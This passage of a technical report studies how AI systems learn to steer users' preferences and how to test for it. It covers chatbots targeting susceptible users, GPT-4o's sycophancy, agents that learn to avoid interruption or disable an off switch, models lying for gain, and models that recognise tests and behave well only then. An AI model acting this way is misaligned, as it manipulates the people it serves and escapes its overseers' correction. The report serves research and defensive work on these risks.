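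In therapy talk, the chatbot learned harmful behaviour even when only 2% of users rewarded it. If it had to treat everyone alike, encouraging harm would increase its total reward only if the gain from each susceptible user were more than 49 times the loss from each of the others. But the chatbot learned to tell the users apart and behaved properly with those who weren't susceptible. It could identify susceptible users from a description of their character or, when Williams and colleagues left no other clue, from their favourite colour. When both kinds of user began with identical messages, it had to judge from how the conversation went, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others. Personalisation therefore removes much of the protection that a resistant majority would otherwise provide.

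Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of mitigation. Mixing in standard safety data did little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. They also had GPT-4o-mini filter out harmful conversations before training, in four versions:

- a general instruction to identify harm
- a list of principles
- a five-point harm scale with a cut-off
- a version that kept the rejected conversations as negative examples

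Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best. In booking assistance, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot then learned to question whether the user should make the trip. The filter had information about the failed booking and instructions to treat hiding it as deception, but it missed this subtler steering. A correction that depends on detecting influence could fail in the same way, because it would remove the reward only for the kinds of influence it detects.

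The main weakness of these experiments is that Williams and colleagues instructed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. The experiments therefore show how training on such feedback affects a model, but not how often real people give it.

A related problem later appeared in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The model generally did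 well in OpenAI's behavioural tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, then began withdrawing it on 28 April.

If OpenAI's explanation is right, the case fits the margin rule. The main signal gave honest answers a lead over flattering ones, and the update reduced that lead while adding a reward for flattery. But OpenAI calls this an early assessment and has not published the signals' weights or separate tests of each change, so the effect of the thumbs-up data alone is unknown. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

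Sycophancy differs from preference influence because the AI is rewarded for going along with views the user already has, but it can still change people. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. The participants also rated the sycophantic models as less biased, so a developer would not have learned of the problem from their feedback.

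### How much comes from the ratings

Researchers have since questioned whether people's ratings are the main cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open language models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One of the largest increases, from 81.8% to 93.5% on agreement with users' opinions, came in a later stage that rewards answers a program can check. However, the evidence from before preference training is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an earlier finding of sycophancy in pretrained models did not replicate on OpenAI's models.

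These results are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theory, which predicts more agreement only where the reward favours it. They provide little evidence about feedback loops, because Yang and colleagues studied a preference stage that used fixed sets of comparisons, with no new ratings from people the finished model had influenced. For designers, the results mean that with a perfectly corrected reward, an AI may still flatter its users out of habit, with no incentive to do so.

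*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looks for the bias in the human ratings. In three sets of comparisons, the researchers measured how much more often people chose the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user's claim was true. They conclude that the data give only weak support to the idea that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

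A weak preference can still matter under strong optimisation. In HH-RLHF, when two answers differed in agreeableness, raters chose the more agreeable one 58.8% of the time. If we treat this as a single Bradley-Terry comparison, the reward gap is 0.35, and optimising with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the more agreeable answer by about 35. For Community Alignment, the factor is 2.7. This rough calculation, made for this report, overstates the harm because it ignores other differences between the answers and includes cases where agreeing was right.

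Bhattacharjee and colleagues found other sources of agreement. They trained a small model on scores from a language-model judge, choosing values such as supportiveness and empathy that seemed likely to make the judge favour agreement. Emphasising those values raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points compared with suppressing them, while randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. Across 14 finished models, putting a user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points without further training. A reward model trained on anonymous ratings would not reveal this effect, because it appears only once the AI has information about the user.

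### Choosing the raters

The datasets differ most when a user has made an invalid moral claim. In those cases, the difference in favour of agreeable answers was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the gap depends partly on who the raters are and what the developers ask them to judge. Chatbot Arena's votes come from people using the models, whereas Community Alignment's raters were recruited in five countries to study how their values differ.

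Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because people favour answers that share their own mistakes. Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to exploit than users, because the AI usually knows nothing about the person rating it. Both points favour raters who have never used the AI. Their ratings approximate the counterfactual repair, because the AI's conversations with its users cannot have changed these raters' preferences.

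Independent raters can judge whether an answer is accurate, but they know less about what this user wanted, which is also the drawback of using a crude estimate of the user's original taste. They also have to read the answers, so an answer that persuades users may persuade them as well. A developer could measure part of this effect by asking raters which plan they favour before they read the assistant's advice, then again afterwards.

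## Learning value estimates and training the policy

A reward model scores one answer at a time, but most of the gain from influencing a user comes later, as with Holtman's panda posts. An agent that plans for later gains needs value estimates, which are learned predictions of the total future reward from a state or action. Compensation also requires these estimates, because it subtracts one predicted total from another.

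### Two estimates that learn at different speeds

An agent that knows the true model of the world can calculate both values in Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward, V*(R, h) − V(R′, π, h). An agent that is still learning has to estimate the first value from users with their original taste and the second from users whose taste has changed. If a recommender explores by opening with a panda in only 2% of visits, one visit in 125 changes a user's taste. The recommender therefore learns the second value much more slowly.

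The value estimate also has to keep up with a policy that training keeps changing. Suppose, in an example constructed for this report, that the recommender begins by showing converts cats and pandas at random. Converts click half the cats and all the pandas, so their last four posts earn about 2.05 clicks. The recommender then learns to show converts only pandas, which immediately raises the true value to 4, but the correction still subtracts 2.05 until the estimate is updated. Opening with a panda now earns 0.4 × (1 + 4 + 0.94 − 2.05), or about 1.55, against 0.97 for five cats, so training pushes the recommender to convert users.

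The correction works again once the estimate passes about 3.5. If each new convert moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the true value, this takes 14 converts. If the company instead makes the same adjustment once a night, the correction stays wrong for two weeks, and users who change their taste in that time keep their new taste afterwards.

While the recommender is getting better at serving converts, a lagging estimate is too low, so the compensation subtracts too little and favours influence. A lag in V*(R, h) has the opposite effect, because it makes converting users look less attractive than it should. The two lags could cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to when one estimate has over a hundred times as much data as the other.

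The error in V(R′, π, h) cancels if the agent plans with the same estimate that the correction subtracts. The error in V*(R, h) remains, and more training on converts does not reduce it, because they no longer have their original taste.

A user's taste may also change many times. *Indifference* (Armstrong, 2019) extends the correction to several agents and to reward functions that can change at every step, with a new corrective reward for each change. If the taste changes ten times, the total correction contains twenty value estimates. If their errors are independent and equally large, the error in the total is about 4.5 times the error in one estimate. In a comment on the post, David Manheim doubts whether anyone can compute such rewards stably, because the optimal policy and the rewards depend on each other.

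### Why some learning agents ignore interruptions

Armstrong has argued that some agents need no compensation at all when people change only their policy, for example by interrupting them. The argument starts from a more general corrective reward, which Armstrong and O'Rourke define for agents whose policy changes along with their reward function:

C = W(π, R, h) − W(π′, R′, h).

Here W is the agent's own estimate of its future reward, and π′ is its policy after the change. An interruption doesn't change the reward function, so R = R′. If the agent's estimates also don't depend on which policy it is following, the two terms are equal and the correction is zero.

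Q-learning, a standard algorithm, produces estimates of this kind, while a similar algorithm called Sarsa does not. Both learn Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, by moving it a little towards a target after each step. The targets are

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward and s′ the next state. Q-learning takes the maximum over all possible next actions. Sarsa uses the action that the agent actually takes next. Q-learning is therefore called off-policy, because it can learn the value of acting optimally while the agent does something else. Sarsa is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including any interruptions.

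*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) uses a warehouse robot to introduce the problem. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of its task, a trip outside is worth only 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong instead model an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy.

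Their proof that Sarsa can still learn to avoid interruptions uses an agent with two options. The first earns 1 per step but passes through a state where people may interrupt the agent, while the second earns 0.9 per step and never leads there. With γ at 0.5, the first option is worth 2 without interruptions and the second 1.8. Once people interrupt the agent at least half the time, Sarsa estimates the first option's value at no more than 1.75 and chooses the second. Q-learning still estimates it at 2, as does a slightly modified Sarsa that learns from the action it would have chosen rather than the one people forced on it.

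The guarantee for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so an interruption during learning cannot be certain to work. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designer has given the agent a correct reward function.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the problem into a small test in which an agent can step on a button to disable its off switch. Its analysis likewise relies on the contrast between off-policy and on-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that the behaviour depends instead on the equation that the value estimates end up satisfying. They compared two on-policy versions of Sarsa, one that learns from the action its policy would choose next and one that learns from the action that actually happens. Only the second disabled the off switch. For Q-learning and the first version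 of Sarsa, the equation leaves out the interruptions.

### Why the argument fails for changed preferences

When a recommender changes a user's taste, the argument fails at its first step because R and R′ are different. The two values therefore differ even if neither depends on the policy. A user whose taste has changed is worth 4 further clicks and an unchanged user at most 0.94, regardless of how the recommender learned those figures.

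Another of Langlois and Everitt's tests helps to explain which changes Q-learning ignores. An agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. A Q-learning agent drank it, because Q-learning ignored the random actions as it ignores interruptions. They point out that the agent would have learned to avoid the whisky if the designer had made drunkenness part of how the environment responds to the agent's chosen actions. A user's taste is part of the environment in this sense. The recommender's posts change it, and the change affects later clicks, so Q-learning includes that effect in its value estimates.

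Q-learning can learn the gain from influence sooner than Sarsa. Suppose a recommender tries panda posts as openers but still shows cats afterwards, even to converts. (This comparison is new.) Sarsa values a panda opener at 0.4 × (1 + 0.94), or about 0.78, below the cats' 0.97. If Q-learning has tried pandas on even a few converts, it values the same opener at 2.0, because its estimate is calculated as if converts will see the best posts for them. Sarsa reaches that figure only once the recommender has started showing converts pandas. So the property that makes Q-learning safe to interrupt doesn't protect against steering here, and can speed it up.

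### Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates

Value estimates also contain random errors. Even if each error is as likely to be too high as too low, an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. Suppose several options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The largest error then averages 0.56σ among 2 options, 1.54σ among 10 and 2.51σ among 100.

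This can lead the recommender to choose an influencing action even without any bias towards influence. Suppose it correctly values five cats at 0.969 clicks. It also has 100 different panda plans, each with a true task value of 0.660, and estimates each with an error of σ = 0.15. The highest of these estimates averages about 0.660 + 2.51 × 0.15 = 1.04, which is more than the value of the cats. With only ten panda plans, the average is 0.89, and the recommender usually chooses the cats.

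Compensation makes the problem worse because it adds noise only to the actions it corrects. The score of a harmless post contains one estimate. The score of an influencing post contains three, its own value and the two in the correction. If the three errors are independent and equally large, the influencing post's score has an error of √3 × σ, or about 1.73σ. With one post of each kind and equal true scores, the recommender still picks the influencing one half the time. With ten of each it does so about 83% of the time, and with a hundred of each about 99%. (These figures are new, and assume that every influencing post needs its own correction. If they all share one, its error moves them up or down together.)

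More data can fix part of this. A recommender that keeps choosing an overrated post observes how many clicks it gets and lowers its estimate. But it never observes what the converted users would have done with their original taste, so an error in that part of the correction can persist indefinitely.

Q-learning also tends to overestimate values because its target uses the highest estimate among the next actions. This favours overrated actions and passes the overestimate back to the previous action. States that the agent rarely visits have the noisiest estimates, so they tend to look better than they are. In a recommender that seldom converts users, these include the states with converted users. A common remedy is to train two separate estimates, using one to choose the next action and the other to value it. This removes most of the overestimation but does not fix a systematic error in the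 correction.

### What the bound on lost return leaves out

A standard result limits how much an agent loses by acting on approximate values. If every estimate is within ε of the optimal value, then always choosing the action with the highest estimate loses at most

2ε/(1 − γ)

of the optimal return. At each step, the chosen action may be overrated by ε and the best one underrated by ε, so the loss is at most 2ε per step, and the discounted sum of these losses gives the formula. With ε at 0.001 and γ at 0.9, the agent loses at most 0.02.

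This bound limits how much return the agent loses, but not how many users it influences. With the two equally clickable captions from earlier, a recommender that always picks the persuasive one loses none of its corrected return, so the bound holds even if ε is zero and every user's taste changes. The reasoning behind the bound does rule out influence that lowers the corrected return by more than 2ε, since the agent would never choose it. It doesn't rule out influence that lowers the return by less, so a designer could find that the trained recommender is within 0.02 of the best possible score without learning how much it steers users.

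### How an outer training loop restores the incentive

Limiting how far ahead an agent plans is another way to stop it from changing users' preferences to earn more reward later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a second training process wrapped around the first can undo the effect of this limit. They call an incentive hidden if a learner doesn't act on it, even though doing so would improve the learner's performance. Changing the learning algorithm can reveal such an incentive even if the reward stays the same.

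Their outer loop was population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate.

One test was a game in which an agent could cooperate or defect at each step. Cooperating lowered its immediate reward by half a point but raised its reward at the next step by a full point. The agent was trained to maximise only its immediate reward (γ = 0), so it should always have defected. It learned to do so without the outer loop, but population-based training with large populations and short intervals often produced agents that cooperated. Similarly, in a prediction task, learners in the outer loop made worse predictions about one quantity because this made another easier to predict later.

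The incentive arises partly because the outer loop evaluates learners over a longer period than they optimise for. But it also appeared when the outer loop ran after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and so is receiving the benefit when the outer loop measures its reward. Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop sometimes picked up the same correlation. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the experimenters gave it a particular starting state and an artificial first memory.

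Context swapping, the method described earlier, is meant to hide the incentive again by repeatedly moving learners between copies of the environment. In the game and the prediction task, it reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with an outer step after every move, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

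Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article always increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Better recommendations could explain some of this extra change. When they compared recommenders with the same accuracy, population-based training produced more change only above 60% accuracy, and less at low accuracy. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the change. They think it was unsuitable because the copies of the environment diverge, so a good recommendation in one may be a bad one in another.

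Developers also use outer loops that they may not think of as training. Suppose a company trains several recommenders with a perfect correction, then tests them on real users and keeps the one with the most clicks. If one of them happens to open with pandas, it gets 2.0 clicks per visit while the others get 0.97, so the company keeps it. The correction therefore has to apply to every score used to select a system, including those used to choose between finished systems.

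### Correcting the outer loop

Farquhar and colleagues did apply their correction to the outer loop. They ran the same news simulation, with 10 types of user, 10 types of article and 20 environments, on 100 random seeds. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, with population-based training every ten steps. The recommenders still learned from the users' actual clicks, but the score used to choose which recommenders to copy was calculated using substituted preferences.

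Farquhar and colleagues tested the policy, state and fixed baselines described earlier. All three slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts with little loss of accuracy, and the policy baseline did slightly better. The correction hardly affected the change in which users visited most often. Farquhar and colleagues had chosen not to protect visit frequency from influence because they consider it fair to win loyalty with good service.

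The three baselines substitute different preferences, so they can't all be accurate, yet each reduced the drift. This fits the earlier argument that a substitute's independence from the AI's influence matters more than its accuracy. But the experiment is a weak test of how much error a correction can tolerate, because the substitutes were all calculated directly from the simulation, so the AI's influence could not enter them through click data, and the size of the errors was never varied.

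Some drift remained even with the correction, as it did with random recommendations. An accurate recommender changes users' interests faster than a random one because it keeps showing people their favourite topics. Context swapping again did badly. It slowed learning at first, which kept drift low, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate and produced more drift than uncorrected training did.

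These recommenders were small networks with one hidden layer of 100 units, and the experimenters wrote the rules for how users changed. The results show that an outer loop can restore an incentive, and that correcting the loop's score can weaken that incentive again. Developers of language models also tune settings and choose between trained versions, but the results give little indication of how large either effect would be for a language model.

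### Accidents during training

Agents also change things by accident while learning, because they have to try actions whose results they don't yet know. In Farquhar and colleagues' ice cream example, an indifferent agent that accidentally pushes the person into the river then takes the short path. If it has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, its average reward is 1.43, compared with 1 for an indifferent agent that never acts at random. Farquhar and colleagues also measured the harm with a score that subtracts 11 for each push. The agent that sometimes acts at random scores 0.9, the one that never does scores 1, and an ordinary agent, which always pushes, scores −1.

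They regard this flexibility as mostly desirable, since the person is already in the river and refusing the short path would not help. But the learning algorithm must not credit the accident with the reward that follows. If it trains an ordinary value estimate on these episodes, pushing the person gets a value close to 10, and the agent starts doing it deliberately. The correction has to apply when the agent learns from the accident as well as when it plans.

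An outer training loop could cause the same problem even if the agent learns nothing from its accidents. If the loop adjusted how often the agent acts at random and judged the results by uncorrected reward, it would select an agent that sometimes steers users by accident, with a reward of 1.43, over one that doesn't, with a reward of 1. The selected agent would still have no incentive to steer users.

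## Testing a trained agent for a remaining incentive to steer

A recommender that changes its users' taste by accident can leave the same click logs as one that does so to earn reward. To tell them apart, a designer has to vary what the agent would gain from influence and check whether its behaviour changes in response. The procedure below has four steps: make users easier or harder to influence, add known errors to the correction, compare the drift in preferences with the drift under a policy that has no incentive, and examine susceptible users separately. Every step except adding known errors draws on published work. That step and the worked figures are new.

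A test can show only whether an agent acts on an incentive. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if the behaviour would improve the agent's performance, "revealed" if the agent would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the agent actually does it. An agent may therefore pass a test because it is too weak, or too briefly trained, to discover that influencing users would improve its performance. To address this, Krueger and colleagues used very simple "unit tests", such as a game in which cooperating increases the reward one step later, where they could be confident that an agent would pursue any incentive revealed to it. But context swapping did well in those unit tests and failed in their simulated recommender, so a designer needs realistic tests too.

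### Making users easier to influence

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Its example is a mouse on an icy floor, with cheese usually to its right. The mouse normally slides in the direction it chooses. If the ice changes so that it usually slips the opposite way, a mouse that learns about the change will set off to the left. This shows that the mouse was choosing its direction because of where it would end up.

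A designer can apply the same principle to a simulated recommender by changing how easily its users' taste shifts while keeping task value fixed. Let c be the chance that a click on the first panda post changes the user's taste, which is 1 in Holtman's example. Five panda posts have a task value of 0.660 clicks and five cat posts 0.969, but the uncorrected return for the panda posts is 0.660 + 1.340c. An uncorrected recommender therefore switches from cats to pandas once c passes 23%, while one with an exact correction opens with cats at every value of c.

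The designer has to retrain the recommender for each value of c, because a finished policy usually cannot adapt. The user model needs retraining too. Kenton and colleagues re-examine the recommender that Everitt and colleagues had judged safe because it maximises predicted clicks instead of real ones. If the predictions come from a model trained on past clicks, a change in how users react to posts will change the predictions, and the recommender will respond even though its causal diagram contains no path through the user's changed taste. A test that kept the old user model would miss this response.

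Only the first post of each visit allows a fair comparison. An indifferent recommender still serves pandas to users who have already come to like them, so the total number of pandas it serves can rise with c even though it has no incentive to make users like pandas.

The test also needs options that are close in task value. In Holtman's example, if the compensation is 5% short, the pandas score at most 0.727, so the recommender shows cats for every c and seems to have no incentive to steer. If the user's original chance of clicking each panda is 49% instead of 40%, the options differ by only 0.035 in task value, and the same recommender switches to pandas once c passes about 46%.

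The most sensitive test uses two equally clickable captions, but an exactly indifferent maximiser still has to break the tie and may happen to pick the persuasive caption every time. The designer should therefore swap the captions' effects in the simulation, so that the other one becomes persuasive, and retrain. If the recommender's choice follows the persuasion across many pairs of captions, it has an incentive to steer, and if it keeps choosing the same captions, it was only breaking ties.

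### Adding errors of known size

A residual incentive may be too weak to change a recommender's behaviour by itself, but a designer can still measure it by weakening the compensation until the behaviour changes. In Holtman's example, the recommender switches from cats to pandas when the compensation leaves about 23% of the influence gain in the score. Suppose the compensation is already 5% short, but the designer doesn't know this. The designer increases the shortfall two percentage points at a time and retrains the recommender after each change. It still shows cats with 18 points added, then switches to pandas with 20. If the original compensation had been exact, the switch would have come at about 23 added points, so it must have been between 3% and 5% short.

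The same step checks that the test works. If the recommender still shows cats after the designer removes the correction entirely, either it did not find the extra clicks during training or the simulation offers none. Its good behaviour with the correction in place is then only weak evidence that the incentive to steer is gone. To test for aversion, the designer can instead subtract too large a correction. To test replacement, the designer can mix a known share of the user's changed taste into the estimate of their original taste and check whether the recommender switches near the predicted 38%.

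This calculation requires the task margin and the influence gain. The designer can get both exactly from a simulation but has to estimate them for real users, so a switch at an unexpected point could mean that one of the estimates is wrong.

### Comparing drift with a policy that has no incentive

Drift in users' preferences is easier to measure than an incentive to steer them, but it is weak evidence of one. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that when a recommender keeps learning from its users, it becomes hard to know whether the system has learned about them, they have changed, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of clickbait and angry posts. Their spread is consistent with recommenders having learned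 that such posts get clicks, but it is probably due at least in part to supply and demand.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* recommends estimating, before deployment, how a system would shift users' preferences and comparing that with a shift the designer considers safe, such as users' natural drift. This comparison helps the designer decide whether the shift is acceptable. To find out whether an incentive caused it, the designer needs to compare the system with one that is just as good at the task but gains nothing from influencing users. Random recommendations are not a suitable comparison, because an accurate recommender moves people towards their favourite topics even without an incentive to do so. In a simulation, the designer can train the comparison system on counterfactual preferences taken directly from the simulator, so errors in modelling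 those preferences can't restore the incentive.

Even a good comparison can miss an incentive to steer. In the earlier case where the user would click 55% of panda posts even with their original taste, a click maximiser and an indifferent recommender both show pandas, so they cause the same drift. The click maximiser still has the incentive, but in this case the incentive doesn't change what it shows.

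### Looking for a few susceptible users

Suppose a company randomly gives some people its assistant and others a comparison assistant with no incentive, then asks everyone which of two plans they prefer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from a share p₁ to a share p₂ at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. For a rise from 50% to 51%, this is about 39,000 per group. With 1,000 per group, the company would have only about a 7% chance of noticing.

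A one-point rise in the average might mean that the assistant nudged everybody slightly, or that 2% of users went from a 50% to a 100% chance of preferring the plan while nobody else changed. The second possibility is realistic, because Williams and colleagues found that chatbots can learn to target a minority of that size and behave well with everyone else.

If the company can recognise the susceptible users, it needs far fewer people. About 12 susceptible users in each group are enough to detect a 50-point shift, and a random sample of 600 people contains 12 on average. If the company has 20 traits to try and doesn't know which one matters, it needs a stricter significance level to avoid false alarms. That raises the requirement to about 21 susceptible users, or 1,050 people, per group, still a small fraction of 39,000.

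The company could find promising traits by sending the assistant the same request from simulated users who differ in one trait, such as loneliness or trust in experts, and checking whether the advice changes. This won't detect an assistant that recognises susceptible people only from how a long conversation unfolds.

### What persuasion studies measure

Simulated users may not respond as people do, so a designer also has to know how far an AI can move real people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. In the first, AI systems moved people's agreement about 13 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. They beat elite competitive debaters, including four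 world champions, by 4.6 points, and in a later experiment they beat professional canvassers by 5.9. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers.

Five to ten months later, only 1.9 points of the initial 12.9-point change in attitudes remained, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. A test that measures preferences only at the end of a conversation will therefore overstate the lasting influence of that conversation, though an assistant that someone talks to every day has many chances to renew the effect. Asking users whether they felt misled can't replace measuring their preferences, because the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things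 up.

Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to persuade, so their results show how well it can persuade but not whether it would choose to. Ability still matters to a designer because a more persuasive AI has a larger influence gain, so a correction that is 5% short leaves it with a larger residual incentive. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also measures ability and reports success rates between 82.2% and 98.8% for eight models, but its definition of persuasion includes changing the opinions of other models as well as people.

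*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, measured how often a model manipulates separately from how well the manipulation works. The study tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a model that had a covert goal and was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt. Others talked to a model that had a covert goal but was told not to deceive. In conversations about public policy, a language-model judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of responses from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of responses from the model told not to deceive.

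The 8.8% shows that a model can manipulate people without being instructed to do so. But the model was still instructed to change their minds, and the researchers did not vary what it would gain by succeeding, so the figure does not show whether the manipulation came from an incentive, from following instructions or from habit. The tactics were also a poor guide to influence, because the two versions often did not differ significantly in how many people they persuaded, and conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to change beliefs less. An assistant that steered users with well-chosen facts could score zero on a count of manipulative tactics.

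### Changing what a model has to gain

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) comes closer to testing incentives, because it varied the rewards in 13,590 scenarios with six models. In one game, two copies of a model divided 100 tokens in proportion to the values they claimed, so each could gain by exaggerating. When the researchers added a penalty large enough to outweigh that gain, the five reasoning models almost stopped lying, which suggests that they had been lying for gain. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model without built-in reasoning, barely changed its behaviour.

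In other tasks, the prompt only restated a goal that the model already had, and the models responded much less on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 did respond in a task where models sorted a user's emails under pressure to hide a topic, and the low average came from the other four models. Zaman and colleagues therefore go too far in calling such stated incentives inert. Still, a tester who only tells a model that it would benefit from influence may get no response from a model that would respond to a real reward.

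These experiments also used finished models, so they show how a model reacts to rewards described in its prompt, not what it would learn if a developer trained it on users' feedback. Testing the training process requires retraining the model, as with the simulated recommender.

Good behaviour in one task was a poor predictor of good behaviour in another. When Zaman and colleagues ranked six models by how much they manipulated, the rankings for different tasks had an average correlation of only 0.055. The most manipulative model in debates was the least manipulative in sales. With six models, a single rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so a modest relationship could have gone undetected, but the data give a designer no reason to assume that an agent that passes on one task will pass on another. Akbulut and colleagues similarly found that results in one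 domain or country did not reliably predict those in another.

### When the model recognises the test

A language model may behave well because it has detected a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised alignment tests and often identified their exact purpose. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the ability to detect tests grew with model size according to a power law.

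*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. In all six models it examined, the best probe had an AUROC above 0.7, meaning that it would rank a random test prompt above a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is evidence that the models represent the difference, but not that they act on it, and the probes may partly be detecting differences in style between the two sets of prompts. Zaman and colleagues did not measure whether their models recognised the tests, which they consider a limitation of manipulation tests for language models in general.

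An incentive to steer could be much harder to detect if the assistant recognises when it is being tested. Suppose an assistant shifts users' preferences by 10 points in ordinary use, from 50% to 60%, but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it never recognised a test, about 385 people per group would be enough to detect the shift. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the average shift falls to one point and the company again needs 39,000 per group. If it recognises every test, no sample is large enough. The company can reduce the problem by randomly assigning real users to the assistant or the comparison system during ordinary use, since their messages contain no artificial test prompts. This exposes some users to any remaining steering, so the simulated tests should come first.

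### What a passed test establishes

A passed test gives an upper limit on the residual incentive δ. For an agent trained with a KL penalty, rearranging the earlier formula for the odds gives

δ = m + β × ln(odds after training / odds under the reference policy),

where the odds are those of choosing the influencing action and m is the task margin. If a strongly optimised recommender always opens with cats in Holtman's example, the designer learns only that the residual incentive is below about 0.309 clicks.

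Equally clickable captions give a much tighter limit because m is zero. Suppose the reference policy picks each caption half the time, β is 0.1, and the trained assistant picks the persuasive one in 5,000 of 10,000 choices. The 95% confidence interval for its true rate reaches about 51%, so the residual incentive is probably no more than 0.004 clicks. More choices would lower this limit but never bring it to zero, so the test cannot prove exact indifference. The limit also holds only for the users, captions, planning horizon and training process that the designer tested. An assistant later retrained with β at 0.001 and a residual incentive of 0.004 clicks would choose the persuasive caption about 98% of the time.

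## Leaving a margin for error

Since tests cannot prove exact indifference, a designer needs an agent that behaves well even if its correction is slightly wrong. The designer can penalise influence, train the agent to lack certain preferences, shorten its planning horizon, keep it close to a trusted policy, or make it act on the most pessimistic of several user models. Each method protects against some errors but not others, and can make the agent worse at its task.

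### Choosing the size of a penalty

The most direct method is to subtract a fixed number of clicks for every user whose taste the recommender changes. If this penalty is larger than the gain the correction missed, the recommender no longer has an incentive to influence users.

Suppose the designer has good reason to think that the compensation in Holtman's example falls short by at most 10%. With five posts, a user whose taste changes clicks at most four more posts than before. A tenth of that is 0.4 clicks, so a penalty of 0.4 clicks per changed user is enough, whatever the user's original taste. (This choice of penalty and the figures for its drawbacks are new to this report.)

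The users in Holtman's example lose nothing, since they should get cats anyway. Users who already like pandas slightly more than cats do lose. They should get pandas, but seeing pandas makes them fonder of pandas, so the penalty counts against that choice. The recommender shows five pandas only when the user's chance of clicking a panda, under their original taste, is above the threshold in the table.

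| Compensation | Penalty per changed user | Recommender shows pandas above |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 50% |
| 10% short | None | 46% |
| 10% short | 0.4 clicks | 51% |
| Exact | 0.4 clicks | 56% |

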